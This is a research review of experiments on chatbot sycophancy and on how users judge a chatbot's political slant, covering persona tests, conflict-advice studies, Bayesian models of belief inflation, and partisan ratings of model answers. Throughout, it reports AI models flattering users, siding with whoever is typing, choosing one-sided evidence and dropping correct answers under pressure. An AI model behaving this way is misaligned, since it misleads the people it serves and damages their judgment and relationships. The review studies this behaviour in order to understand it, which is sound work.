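Telling a model the same story from both sides is more informative. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 conflicts, each written once from each person's point of view. The table shows how often each persona told both people that they were not at fault, along with results from other tests. The last column gives results from a test in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer.

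| Persona | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Correct answers after pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 20.3% | 19.4% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 78.4% | 50.5% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94.3% | 58.8% | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.3% | 71.6% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

Some quarrels are nobody's fault, so clearing both sides of blame is not always sycophantic. But the hard-sycophantic persona cleared both sides about three times as often as the objective persona did in the same quarrels, and only its instructions can explain the difference. The two sycophantic personas validated users equally often but differed greatly in how well they held on to correct answers, so a model's warm tone is a poor predictor of how easily it abandons them.

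Newer models have the same tendency. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how 102 models from 17 companies responded to users who were leaning one way on a decision. All 102 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

### Advice about personal conflicts

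Cheng and colleagues also tested how sycophancy affects the people who receive it. In one experiment, 804 people each imagined themselves in one of four conflicts for which the Reddit forum had blamed the poster. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or blamed them.

In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The system prompt told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table compares people who got the approving chatbot with those who got the disapproving one.

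| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

On a seven-point scale, participants' belief that they were right differed by 2.04 points for imagined conflicts and 1.04 for real ones. Their willingness to repair the relationship, which included apologising, differed by 1.45 points for imagined conflicts and 0.49 for real ones.

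The disapproving chatbot may have caused part of these differences. No participants talked to a neutral one, so the experiments can't show how much approval strengthened people's convictions and how much criticism weakened them. It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been correct.

After seeing the AI's advice, participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of it. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to find comments that the AI was objective, fair or unbiased. They appeared in 7% of reflections about the sycophantic model and 8% of those about the non-sycophantic one, and the difference was not significant. Participants had to bring up objectivity themselves, so more of them may have thought the AI was objective than these figures show.

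The researchers in the live experiment chose each chatbot's verdict before the user typed anything, so neither chatbot was objective. A user who sees only one conversation can't easily tell a predetermined verdict from a fair one. She could learn more by describing the same quarrel in a new chat as if she were the other person. If the chatbot sides with whoever is typing both times, its support is little evidence of who was right.

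When *Science* published the research under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people. All participants read the same kinds of replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and thought its advice was worse, but a sycophantic reply affected their judgment of the conflict about as much either way. So the effect doesn't require people to believe that machines are especially neutral.

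Agreement had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective. Seeming objective may make an adviser more persuasive. But the researchers did not control who saw the adviser as objective, and some participants may have seen it that way because its reply had already persuaded them.

### Why agreeing chatbots seem unbiased

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, asked people directly about bias. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, another with one instructed to question them, and a third with an ordinary one. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

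The second experiment had 1,019 participants, used GPT-5, and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

Iyer reports that the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The disagreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity. These shifts are small, but each came from a single short conversation.

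People viewed the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased, but in both cases the chatbot's position depended on the user's. A supporter and an opponent of gun control would each have called the chatbot that agreed with them fair, although the same instructions had produced both sets of arguments.

It can be reasonable to treat a source's agreement with you as evidence that it is less biased. If the tenant has good reason to believe she is right, she should expect an accurate source to agree with her. How strongly the chatbot's agreement suggests that it is objective depends on what she thinks it might be otherwise.

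In an invented example, a user is 80% sure of her view and thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is objective. An objective chatbot reaches the right answer 90% of the time. One that isn't objective might have a fixed slant that is equally likely to favour either side, or it might be sycophantic and agree with users 95% of the time. The table gives the chance she should assign to the chatbot being objective after it agrees with her.

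| Alternative she considers | If it agrees with her | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed slant | 60% | 34% |
| Sycophancy | 44% | 84% |

Agreement makes a chatbot seem more objective to a user who considers only that it might have a fixed slant. If she considers only that it might be sycophantic, agreement should make her more suspicious, and disagreement is good evidence that its answers don't depend on her views.

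Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues seem to have had only a fixed slant in mind when they gave their ratings. They may also have disliked hearing objections. People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations. Participants who were thinking about political bias might not have considered sycophancy.

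In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation. Some chatbots presented facts for or against the user's view, while others agreed or disagreed without presenting facts. Agreement made attitudes more extreme than disagreement did only when the chatbots presented facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So people's opinions apparently moved because the facts were one-sided, and those facts might all be true.

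### Opinions after talking to a less agreeable chatbot

Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three proposals with one of their four personas. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each discussion. In the table, an opinion "strengthened" if it moved further from neutral.

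| Persona | Confidence fell | Opinion changed | Opinion strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 13.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% |
| Baseline | 3.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 7.0% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 9.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% |

The persona made no significant difference to how often opinions changed (p = 0.671). This does not contradict Rathje and colleagues, who measured how extreme opinions became. Two chatbots can change opinions equally often but in different directions, and the objective persona strengthened opinions less often than the others did. With only about 50 people per persona, the study was probably also too small to detect an average shift of two or three points out of 100.

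After adjusting for other differences, the odds that a participant's confidence fell were about five times as high with the objective persona as with the baseline. This result is only suggestive, because the overall test across the four personas was just short of significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes (p = 0.056). The average change in confidence did not differ significantly between personas.

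Participants' ratings of the chatbots differed more clearly. On five-point scales, they gave the objective persona an average of 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. They also found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than the other three chatbots, although it had best withstood pressure to give wrong answers.

Participants had not seen those tests, so they were not knowingly choosing inaccuracy. The objective persona may also have disagreed less tactfully, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. A user who trusts a chatbot less when it argues with her may be reacting to either.

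### How a rational user can become surer without learning

These experiments do not show whether agreement misleads only users who reason badly. Batista and Griffiths argue that it can also mislead users who reason well. In their analysis, the user follows Bayes' theorem perfectly, and the user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world.

The user starts with some data, d₀, and gives each possible explanation, h, a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one explanation, h\*, and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with a new example, d₁, and she updates her beliefs:

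p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An unbiased chatbot draws each example from the real process, regardless of the user's guess, h\*. As the examples accumulate, her beliefs settle on the explanation that best fits reality. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws from p(d | h\*), the distribution of examples she would see if her guess were right. She treats each example as independent evidence, although the chatbot chose it to fit her guess. She therefore becomes increasingly confident in h\*, whether or not it is true.

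An example with invented numbers shows the effect. After seeing 2-4-6, a user thinks there is a 70% chance that the hidden rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 30% chance that it is "any even numbers". Ten sequences fit the narrow rule, and a hundred fit the broad one, including those ten. She suggests the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12.

She reasons that a random sequence would be 8-10-12 one time in ten under the narrow rule and one time in a hundred under the broad rule. That likelihood ratio of 10 raises her confidence from 70% to 96%. But the chatbot produced an example to fit her suggestion and would have done so under either rule, so the correct ratio is 1 and she should still be 70% sure. The tenant makes the same mistake if she counts the chatbot's four reasons as a fair sample of the evidence on rent control.

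Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across many such users doesn't change. In the example, 70% of users suggest the narrow rule and become 96% sure of it. The other 30% suggest the broad rule and get a random even sequence. Nine times in ten the sequence breaks the narrow rule, and they drop that rule entirely. One time in ten it fits, and they also become 96% sure of the narrow rule. The average belief in the narrow rule is then 0.73 × 96%, which is still 70%, so the group is no closer to the truth even though nearly everyone in it has become more certain.

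The proof assumes that users pick an explanation at random, in proportion to how likely they think it is. If everyone instead suggested the explanation they thought most likely, all the users in this example would suggest the narrow rule, and the average would also rise to 96%. If that rule was wrong, the group would end up further from the truth than it started.

### The number-rule experiment

To test the analysis, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they typed a guess into a chatbot running GPT-5.1 and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. After each of the first two rounds, the chatbot gave them another sequence.

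| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

All the sequences in the first three rows also obeyed the true rule, so those chatbots did not mislead anyone with false examples. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. They also became much less confident, which was appropriate for the many who were still wrong.

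A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking enthusiastically but not told how to choose sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so the praising chatbot did no more damage than the ordinary one. This fits the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which selected facts affected opinions but validation alone did not.

The results only partly support the analysis. Sequences that contradicted a participant's guess lowered confidence but did not lead to significantly more discoveries than sequences that fit it. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the other groups, perhaps because the game was frustrating, but too few to explain a fivefold difference.

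It's also unclear whether the ordinary chatbot was being sycophantic or just responding helpfully, since someone who suggests a rule might reasonably want to see an example of it. But a participant who had typed "Show me a sequence that breaks my rule" would have had a better chance of finding out that the rule was wrong.

### Why an agreeable chatbot can bring people closer together

In an experiment on whether chatbots push people further in the direction they already lean, people with opposite leanings moved closer together. From all this, one would expect them to move further apart, and 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result did expect that.

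In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each made 10 of 30 possible decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much of $3 to give a stranger. Before each decision, they indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked for a few minutes with a chatbot running GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The opening message suggested to them included their leaning.

The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But talking to it reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap among those who decided alone. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When the system prompt made the chatbot more sycophantic, the share of supportive considerations rose to 77%, and the gap no longer differed significantly from the one without a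 chatbot.

Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments disappears once one looks at what each agreeing chatbot was up against.

| Experiment | Agreeing chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Instructed to approve | One instructed to disapprove | People much surer they were right |
| Rathje and colleagues | Instructed to affirm | A chat about pets | Attitudes slightly more extreme |
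| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | A chat about pets | No significant change in extremity |
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary | Random examples | Far fewer found the rule |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chat | Choices closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Instructed to be more sycophantic | No chat | No significant difference |

The largest effects on people's opinions appear when a chatbot that agrees is compared with one that disapproves outright. In the two experiments that compared an ordinary chatbot with no relevant conversation, the chatbot did not make people more extreme. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with a better source of evidence, but a chatbot can be worse than that source and still be better than nothing.

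The chatbots also differed in how much contrary information they gave. More than a third of the points Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, whereas examples chosen to fit a guess contain nothing against it. Across the 30 tasks, choices converged less when a larger share of the arguments supported the user. That share predicted the effect better than flattery did.

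People's preferences also depended on the alternative. They seem to dislike criticism more than they want extra flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments liked a chatbot that took their side better than one that condemned them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain's participants rated the sycophantic personas no higher than the baseline.

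Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and allow for it. In its simplest form:

what the user infers = what the evidence supports + actual slant − expected slant

Suppose the evidence is 2 points against the tenant's leaning, and the chatbot's sycophancy adds 3 points in its favour. The answer seems to support her by 1 point. If she expects a slant of 3, she subtracts it and correctly concludes that the evidence is 2 points against her. If the chatbot adds 5 points, she still subtracts only 3 and concludes that the evidence is balanced. Users would apply the discounting principle well with a typical chatbot but too weakly with an unusually sycophantic one.

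Consistent with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, who would have a better idea of how much to discount the chatbot's answers. But frequent users may differ from other people in many other ways, and the experiment did not measure how much slant participants expected. It also measured decisions rather than impressions of the chatbot, and a participant could use its arguments sensibly and still come away thinking it was on their side.

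Knowing about sycophancy may not fully protect a user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic but not how much. In this model, the user can still become convinced of something false, even when the chatbot is sycophantic only half the time. The risk falls once more than about 60% of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, because the user soon notices and stops believing it.

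## How users judge a chatbot's politics

People probably ascribe political attitudes to a chatbot more readily than any other kind. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports, from a survey, that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. A tenant who asks a chatbot about rent control might easily generalize from its answer and tell her friend that the chatbot is conservative.

An answer can look slanted because the model leans that way by default, because someone asked it to take a side, or because of the reader's own politics. A user who sees only one answer can't tell which of these is the cause, but researchers can find out by changing one and holding the other two constant.

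### The same answers judged by both parties

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies without asking them to take a side. One question was whether the United States should abolish or retain the death penalty. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each.

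Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought the slant was larger. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which on average they saw as close to neutral.

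Republicans and Democrats read the same answers, so the difference in how much slant they saw must come from the readers. For example, if an answer sits 1 point left of centre and each reader's idea of the centre lies half a point toward their own side, Republicans will see 1.5 points of left slant and Democrats 0.5. If the answer were exactly central, Republicans would see half a point of left slant and Democrats half a point of right slant. So when Democrats also call an answer left-leaning, that is fairly good evidence that it is.

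These results are also evidence about the models, because the leaning recurred across many neutral questions. They gave users in 2025 good reason to say that chatbots tended to lean left, and they give the tenant a reason to doubt that her chatbot is conservative.

But the judges had not written the prompts, and the prompts contained no leading questions. Hall says that leading questions and the effects of personalisation are left for future work. The three researchers told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they were measuring how users perceive "the default slant of models in practice". The study can't show whether people who ask a one-sided question take that into account when they judge the answer.

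Hiding the models' names also hid which company made each one, and this information may affect how ordinary users judge the answers. In the poll that Axios (2026) reports, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. People who already distrust a company may read its chatbot's answers less generously, although the poll did not test this.

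### What a request for neutrality changed

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also gave models a short instruction to be neutral. This reduced the left slant people saw in the answers, particularly among Republicans. Polarization Research Lab reports that users were more satisfied with the neutral answers, and Harrison adds that people trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the models that produced them.

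The models' default leaning was therefore steady across questions but easy to change. A company could change its chatbot's apparent politics by adding such an instruction to its system prompt, without retraining the model.

Some of the change may have been in vocabulary. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful", which readers may take as a sign of fairness whatever the arguments. Hall acknowledges that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong.

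### Approval of default and one-sided answers

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, compared all three sources of slant in one experiment. They took 200 Reddit questions, some neutral and some charged, on 20 American political issues and collected default answers from five models. They also had GPT 5.4 argue each side and write a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side. Each of 7,434 Americans gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it or what instructions the model had followed.

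The table gives average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The groups are people who took the more conservative or the more liberal position on the issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
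| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

GPT had the largest default lean of the five chatbots, but an instruction to argue the conservative side more than reversed it. Someone who read only that answer would have thought GPT usually leaned conservative, the opposite of its default. The tenant's prompt was the same kind of instruction.

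Readers' own political side mattered about as much as the instruction. One group rated the conservative argument 0.74 and the other rated it 0.48, though both had read the same texts. This influence remained when people were asked about fairness instead of approval. They rated an answer that argued only their own side about as fair as the balanced one, with a difference of at most 2% on average. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that people viewed chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased.

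Participants' ratings of the seven statements, including ones about bias and trust in the model, all correlated strongly with one another. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure one thing, approval influenced by ideology. A low rating for fairness may therefore mean mainly that the reader disliked the answer. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

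In a run of the perceived-slant study from late summer 2025, Hall found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that evaluators had scored as unslanted. If people tend to call an answer unslanted because they like it, these ratings may not show that they prefer balance. Stray and colleagues fixed the content of the one-sided and balanced answers in advance, and found that participants approved of their own side's argument slightly more than of the balanced one.

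Calling a chatbot conservative or liberal also assumes that its views on different issues go together. In Stray and colleagues' data, opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal-conservative divide, and many participants held a mixture of positions. The models also took mixed positions. Grok's default answers, for example, pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Even a reliable answer on one issue, such as rent control, would therefore be weak evidence of a chatbot's overall politics.

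Opinions about particular chatbots can also go out of date. Grok ranked as the most left-slanted model in Hall's 2025 study, but a later version showed almost no overall lean in the 2026 experiment. The two studies asked different questions, so changes to the model may not explain all of the difference.

### Chatbots labelled Democrat or Republican

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1. Participants first chose a political issue and described their position on it. The chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and the researchers randomly assigned it to agree or disagree with the participant's position.

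The chatbot had to say outright in its first message that it agreed or disagreed. After up to four exchanges, participants reported whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views, and 26.6% of them gave an answer that did not match the chatbot's instructions.

| Chatbot's party | Chatbot's instruction | Participants who misread its stance |
|---|---|---|
| Same as participant's | Agree | 3.5% (17 of 488) |
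| Same as participant's | Disagree | 46.4% (233 of 502) |
| Opposing | Agree | 18.5% (92 of 496) |
| Opposing | Disagree | 37.2% (185 of 497) |

Participants missed disagreement much more often than agreement. They also made more mistakes when the stance didn't fit the party. People who expect a fellow Democrat to agree with them may mistake a polite objection for agreement, just as Snyder and Frankel's participants saw more anxiety when they expected to see it.

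However, some participants who reported that the chatbot mostly agreed with them may have described the conversation accurately. Its instructions for disagreeing included keeping a respectful tone and correcting the belief that the parties are far apart, which could have led it to emphasize common ground. Kim and colleagues had lengthened these instructions because the model tended to be too accommodating, especially toward members of its assigned party. Before the study, one researcher checked 100 simulated replies and found that 97 clearly followed the instructions, but this is weak evidence about the later turns of real conversations.

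Researchers could find out whether the chatbot's wording or the readers' expectations cause the misjudgments by giving the transcripts to new readers, with the party labels removed from half of them. If readers misjudged the stance just as often without the labels, the cause would be the wording. Otherwise, it would be their expectations.

Participants also drew conclusions about real people. Those who talked to an opposing-party chatbot that agreed with them later placed the opposing party 11.3 points closer to their own view, on a 100-point scale, than those whose own-party chatbot had agreed with them. Yet they rated the chatbot below average on how accurately it represented the party. At least a month later, the difference had fallen to 4.6 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

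Kim and colleagues picked the chatbot's stance at random, so its agreement carried no information about the opposing party, but participants didn't know that. The chatbot presented its stance as "the viewpoint of many" Democrats or Republicans. A person could reasonably give that a little weight, since the model was trained on a great deal of political text, but an 11-point shift seems larger than that would justify.

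### Political distance from a fact-checking chatbot

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent ...*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether people ignore what a chatbot tells them when they think its politics are far from their own. In the study, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a chatbot about each one in their own words, and rated their trust again.

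Both chatbots ran on GPT 5.1. The researchers gave one a left-leaning persona and left-leaning news sources, and the other a right-leaning persona and right-leaning sources. In the first study each participant used both, and in the second each chose one. Afterwards participants placed themselves and the chatbot on seven-point political scales, and the researchers took the difference:

perceived distance = |participant's politics − politics the participant attributes to the chatbot|

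A slightly liberal person who considers the chatbot moderate is at a distance of 1 from it. In the first study, participants who weren't moderates generally felt farther from the chatbot designed to oppose their politics. But the two sets of ratings overlapped a lot. If we picked one rating at random for each kind of chatbot, the opposing chatbot would be farther away only 29 percentage points more often than it would be closer.

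The distance made little difference to whether people believed the chatbot. When it correctly confirmed a true headline, trust rose by 0.93 points out of 5 in the first study and 1.09 in the second. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much. Perceived distance had a detectable effect only for true headlines in the first study, where it depended on how far the headline itself was from the participant's politics:

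change in trust per point of perceived distance = 0.099 − 0.051 × headline's distance

Each extra point of distance from the chatbot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 for a headline 4 points away, but made practically no difference for one 2 points away. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines or in the second study, where most people had chosen a chatbot that shared their politics.

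So people can consider a chatbot partisan and still accept its verdict on a fact. This is reasonable if the verdicts are usually right, as they were here, and it makes a rating of a chatbot's politics a poor guide to its influence. Participants also rated the chatbot after the fact-checking, so those who disliked a verdict may have placed the chatbot further from their own politics because of it.

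Participants who called the left-leaning chatbot left-leaning were correct, because the researchers had configured it that way for every user. They also had strong hints from the examples of their chatbot's news sources they saw before starting, such as *The Guardian* for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News for the right-leaning one, and from coloured badges in the answers that showed each source's politics. Participants typed their own questions, but the main analysis did not include the wording, so it can't show whether a hostile question made a chatbot seem more partisan.

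### Default and requested slant in history summaries

A slanted answer can also affect readers who make no judgment about the chatbot. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the 1919 Seattle General Strike and of student protests in 1968 for more teaching about ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read a factually accurate GPT-4o summary with default, liberal or conservative framing.

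Readers then gave their own opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The default summaries moved opinions about half as far as summaries requested with a liberal framing. Shu and colleagues attribute this to latent bias, a slant the model has without being asked for one. Their explanation assumes that Wikipedia is neutral. The default summaries are only 0.05 above the midpoint between the two requested framings, which is about 3.52. That midpoint may not be neutral either, because the model may have followed one request more fully than the other.

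The liberal framing had a similar effect on liberal, moderate and conservative readers. The conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives, and the default summaries had no significant effect within any single group. In an interview for Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), Karell called the effects modest. The researchers had chosen little-known events because people already have firm opinions about famous ones, so a summary of the September 11 attacks, for example, would probably have a smaller effect.

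The readers did not write the prompts, and Shu and colleagues measured the readers' opinions of strikes and school curricula, not of GPT-4o. The experiment therefore can't show whether readers absorbed the slant without noticing it, or noticed it and blamed the model for a framing that the researchers had requested.

### Which designs can show over-attribution

An experiment can show over-attribution only if it compares what people believe about a model with the model's answers to other prompts. None of these experiments makes this comparison for a chatbot's politics.

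| Experiment | Source of the slant | What people judged | What a test of over-attribution would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Mostly the model's default | Slant of each answer | Predictions after a leading prompt |
| Stray and colleagues | Default or an instruction | Approval of the answer, trust in the model | Predictions of the model's default answer |
| Kim and colleagues | A random instruction | Whether the chatbot agreed | Predictions of its stance toward someone else |
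| He and colleagues | Persona and news sources | The chatbot's politics | Predictions without the persona |
| Shu and colleagues | Default or an instruction | The readers' own opinions | Any judgment of the model |

The first design shows how people perceive chatbot answers, and it can also support a correct claim about the models' defaults because it pools many answers. In the study by He and colleagues, participants did answer questions about the chatbot itself, but they had no reason to expect the same model to behave differently for someone else.

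Stray and colleagues came closer by asking whether people trusted the model. Someone who distrusts GPT after reading an argument it was instructed to write is judging the model by what the instruction produced. But participants couldn't see the instruction, so even if they judged the model wrongly, they weren't failing to consider something they knew.

Kim and colleagues' design would need the smallest change, an added question asking each participant what the same chatbot would have said if they had written the opposite opinion. Their agreeing chatbot had instructions to support whatever position the participant had described, so it would have argued for tariffs with one person and against them with the next. Anyone who expected it to disagree with the opposite opinion would be attributing their own opinion to the chatbot.

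## When users notice the effect of their prompts, and what helps them notice

In most of the mistakes in these experiments, people credit a speaker with something that a prompt produced. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame their own prompts for a tendency of the chatbot. Suppose the company behind the tenant's app has told its chatbot to agree with everyone. She says she thinks rent control harms tenants, the chatbot agrees, and she decides that she must have worded the question badly. She has missed the chatbot's tendency to agree, which every other user of the app will also encounter. This is under-attribution, which means crediting a chatbot with a weaker tendency than its answers to other prompts support.

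### Novices who blamed their own prompts

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates with a little knowledge of machine learning repair two faulty programs. Each program trained a model to sort data into two classes and contained four planted errors. The students wrote down their guesses about what was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help. They used a different chatbot for each program, but nobody told them the two would behave differently.

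Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. In a hidden step, another model compared the student's messages with the solutions and passed any likely misconceptions to the chatbot. Only one chatbot had a system prompt that encouraged sycophancy, so it tended to confirm the misconceptions, while the other tended to correct them.

With the corrective chatbot, students closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5%, which was not significantly more than zero. Students asked the two chatbots questions based on misconceptions about equally often and relied on their advice to a similar degree. But they acted on bad advice for about 47% of their work with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

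Afterwards, the students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. They did notice some difference, since they rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, felt more engaged when using it and thought the program had improved more. When interviewers asked about differences between the chatbots, 12 of the 24 students reported none, five mentioned things such as formatting or tone, and only seven described anything like sycophancy.

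Several students who noticed a difference thought they had caused it. One believed they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked any open-ended questions. A third said it "just validated my ideas, but it could have been the way I prompted".

These students were partly right. In tests before the experiment, the two chatbots gave similar answers to open-ended questions and differed mainly when a question contained a misconception. The student who regretted not asking open-ended questions would probably have got better help by asking them. But the other chatbot corrected misconceptions in the same kinds of question, and both chatbots shared GPT-4.1's weights, so the difference came from the system prompt. The students underestimated a steady tendency of the chatbot they were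 using, although they would also have been wrong to blame the weights.

Their reasoning was also fairly sensible given what they had seen. The program, their questions and the chatbot had all changed between the two sessions, and they had no particular reason to suspect a hidden instruction. Asking both chatbots the same mistaken question would have quickly separated these causes.

Bo and colleagues' experiment probably makes sycophancy look more harmful and harder to notice than it usually is. They encouraged students to put their guesses in their questions, and the hidden step made the corrective chatbot unusually good at spotting mistakes. The students also had only fifteen minutes to get to know the chatbot. The ratings in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* showed that people notice sycophancy better when researchers ask them about it directly, although they saw a smaller difference in uncritical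 agreement between more and less sycophantic chatbots in personal conversations than in moral ones.

Sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, but those students were no more likely to notice it. One student said of being absorbed in the task, "you are following down the same path and don't notice". This fits the finding that busy listeners fail to correct their first impressions.

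### Noticing a chatbot that gives way

A change of position within one conversation may be easier to notice. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had about two thirds of their 266 American participants debate a controversial topic with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. They instructed the chatbot to start on the opposite side from the participant. On a five-point scale, the gap between the participant's position and the standard chatbot's shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71, mostly because the chatbot changed its position.

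Participants then rated how similar the chatbot's position had been to theirs at the start and at the end. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people saw a much smaller change than the actual one, but this is hard to judge because the two changes were measured on different scales. The measured gap between the chatbot's position and the participant's narrowed by 1.77 points on a scale with a range of 4 (44%), after adjusting for changes in a control group. Perceived similarity rose by 2.32 points on a scale with a range of 8 (29%). By this rough comparison, people noticed about two thirds of the change.

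At least half of the participants also rated the chatbot's sycophancy at or above the neutral midpoint, 5 out of 9. They had seen the chatbot take one position and then soften it. The tenant's chatbot agreed with her premise from its first sentence, so she had no earlier position to compare with its answer.

### How ChatGPT users test it

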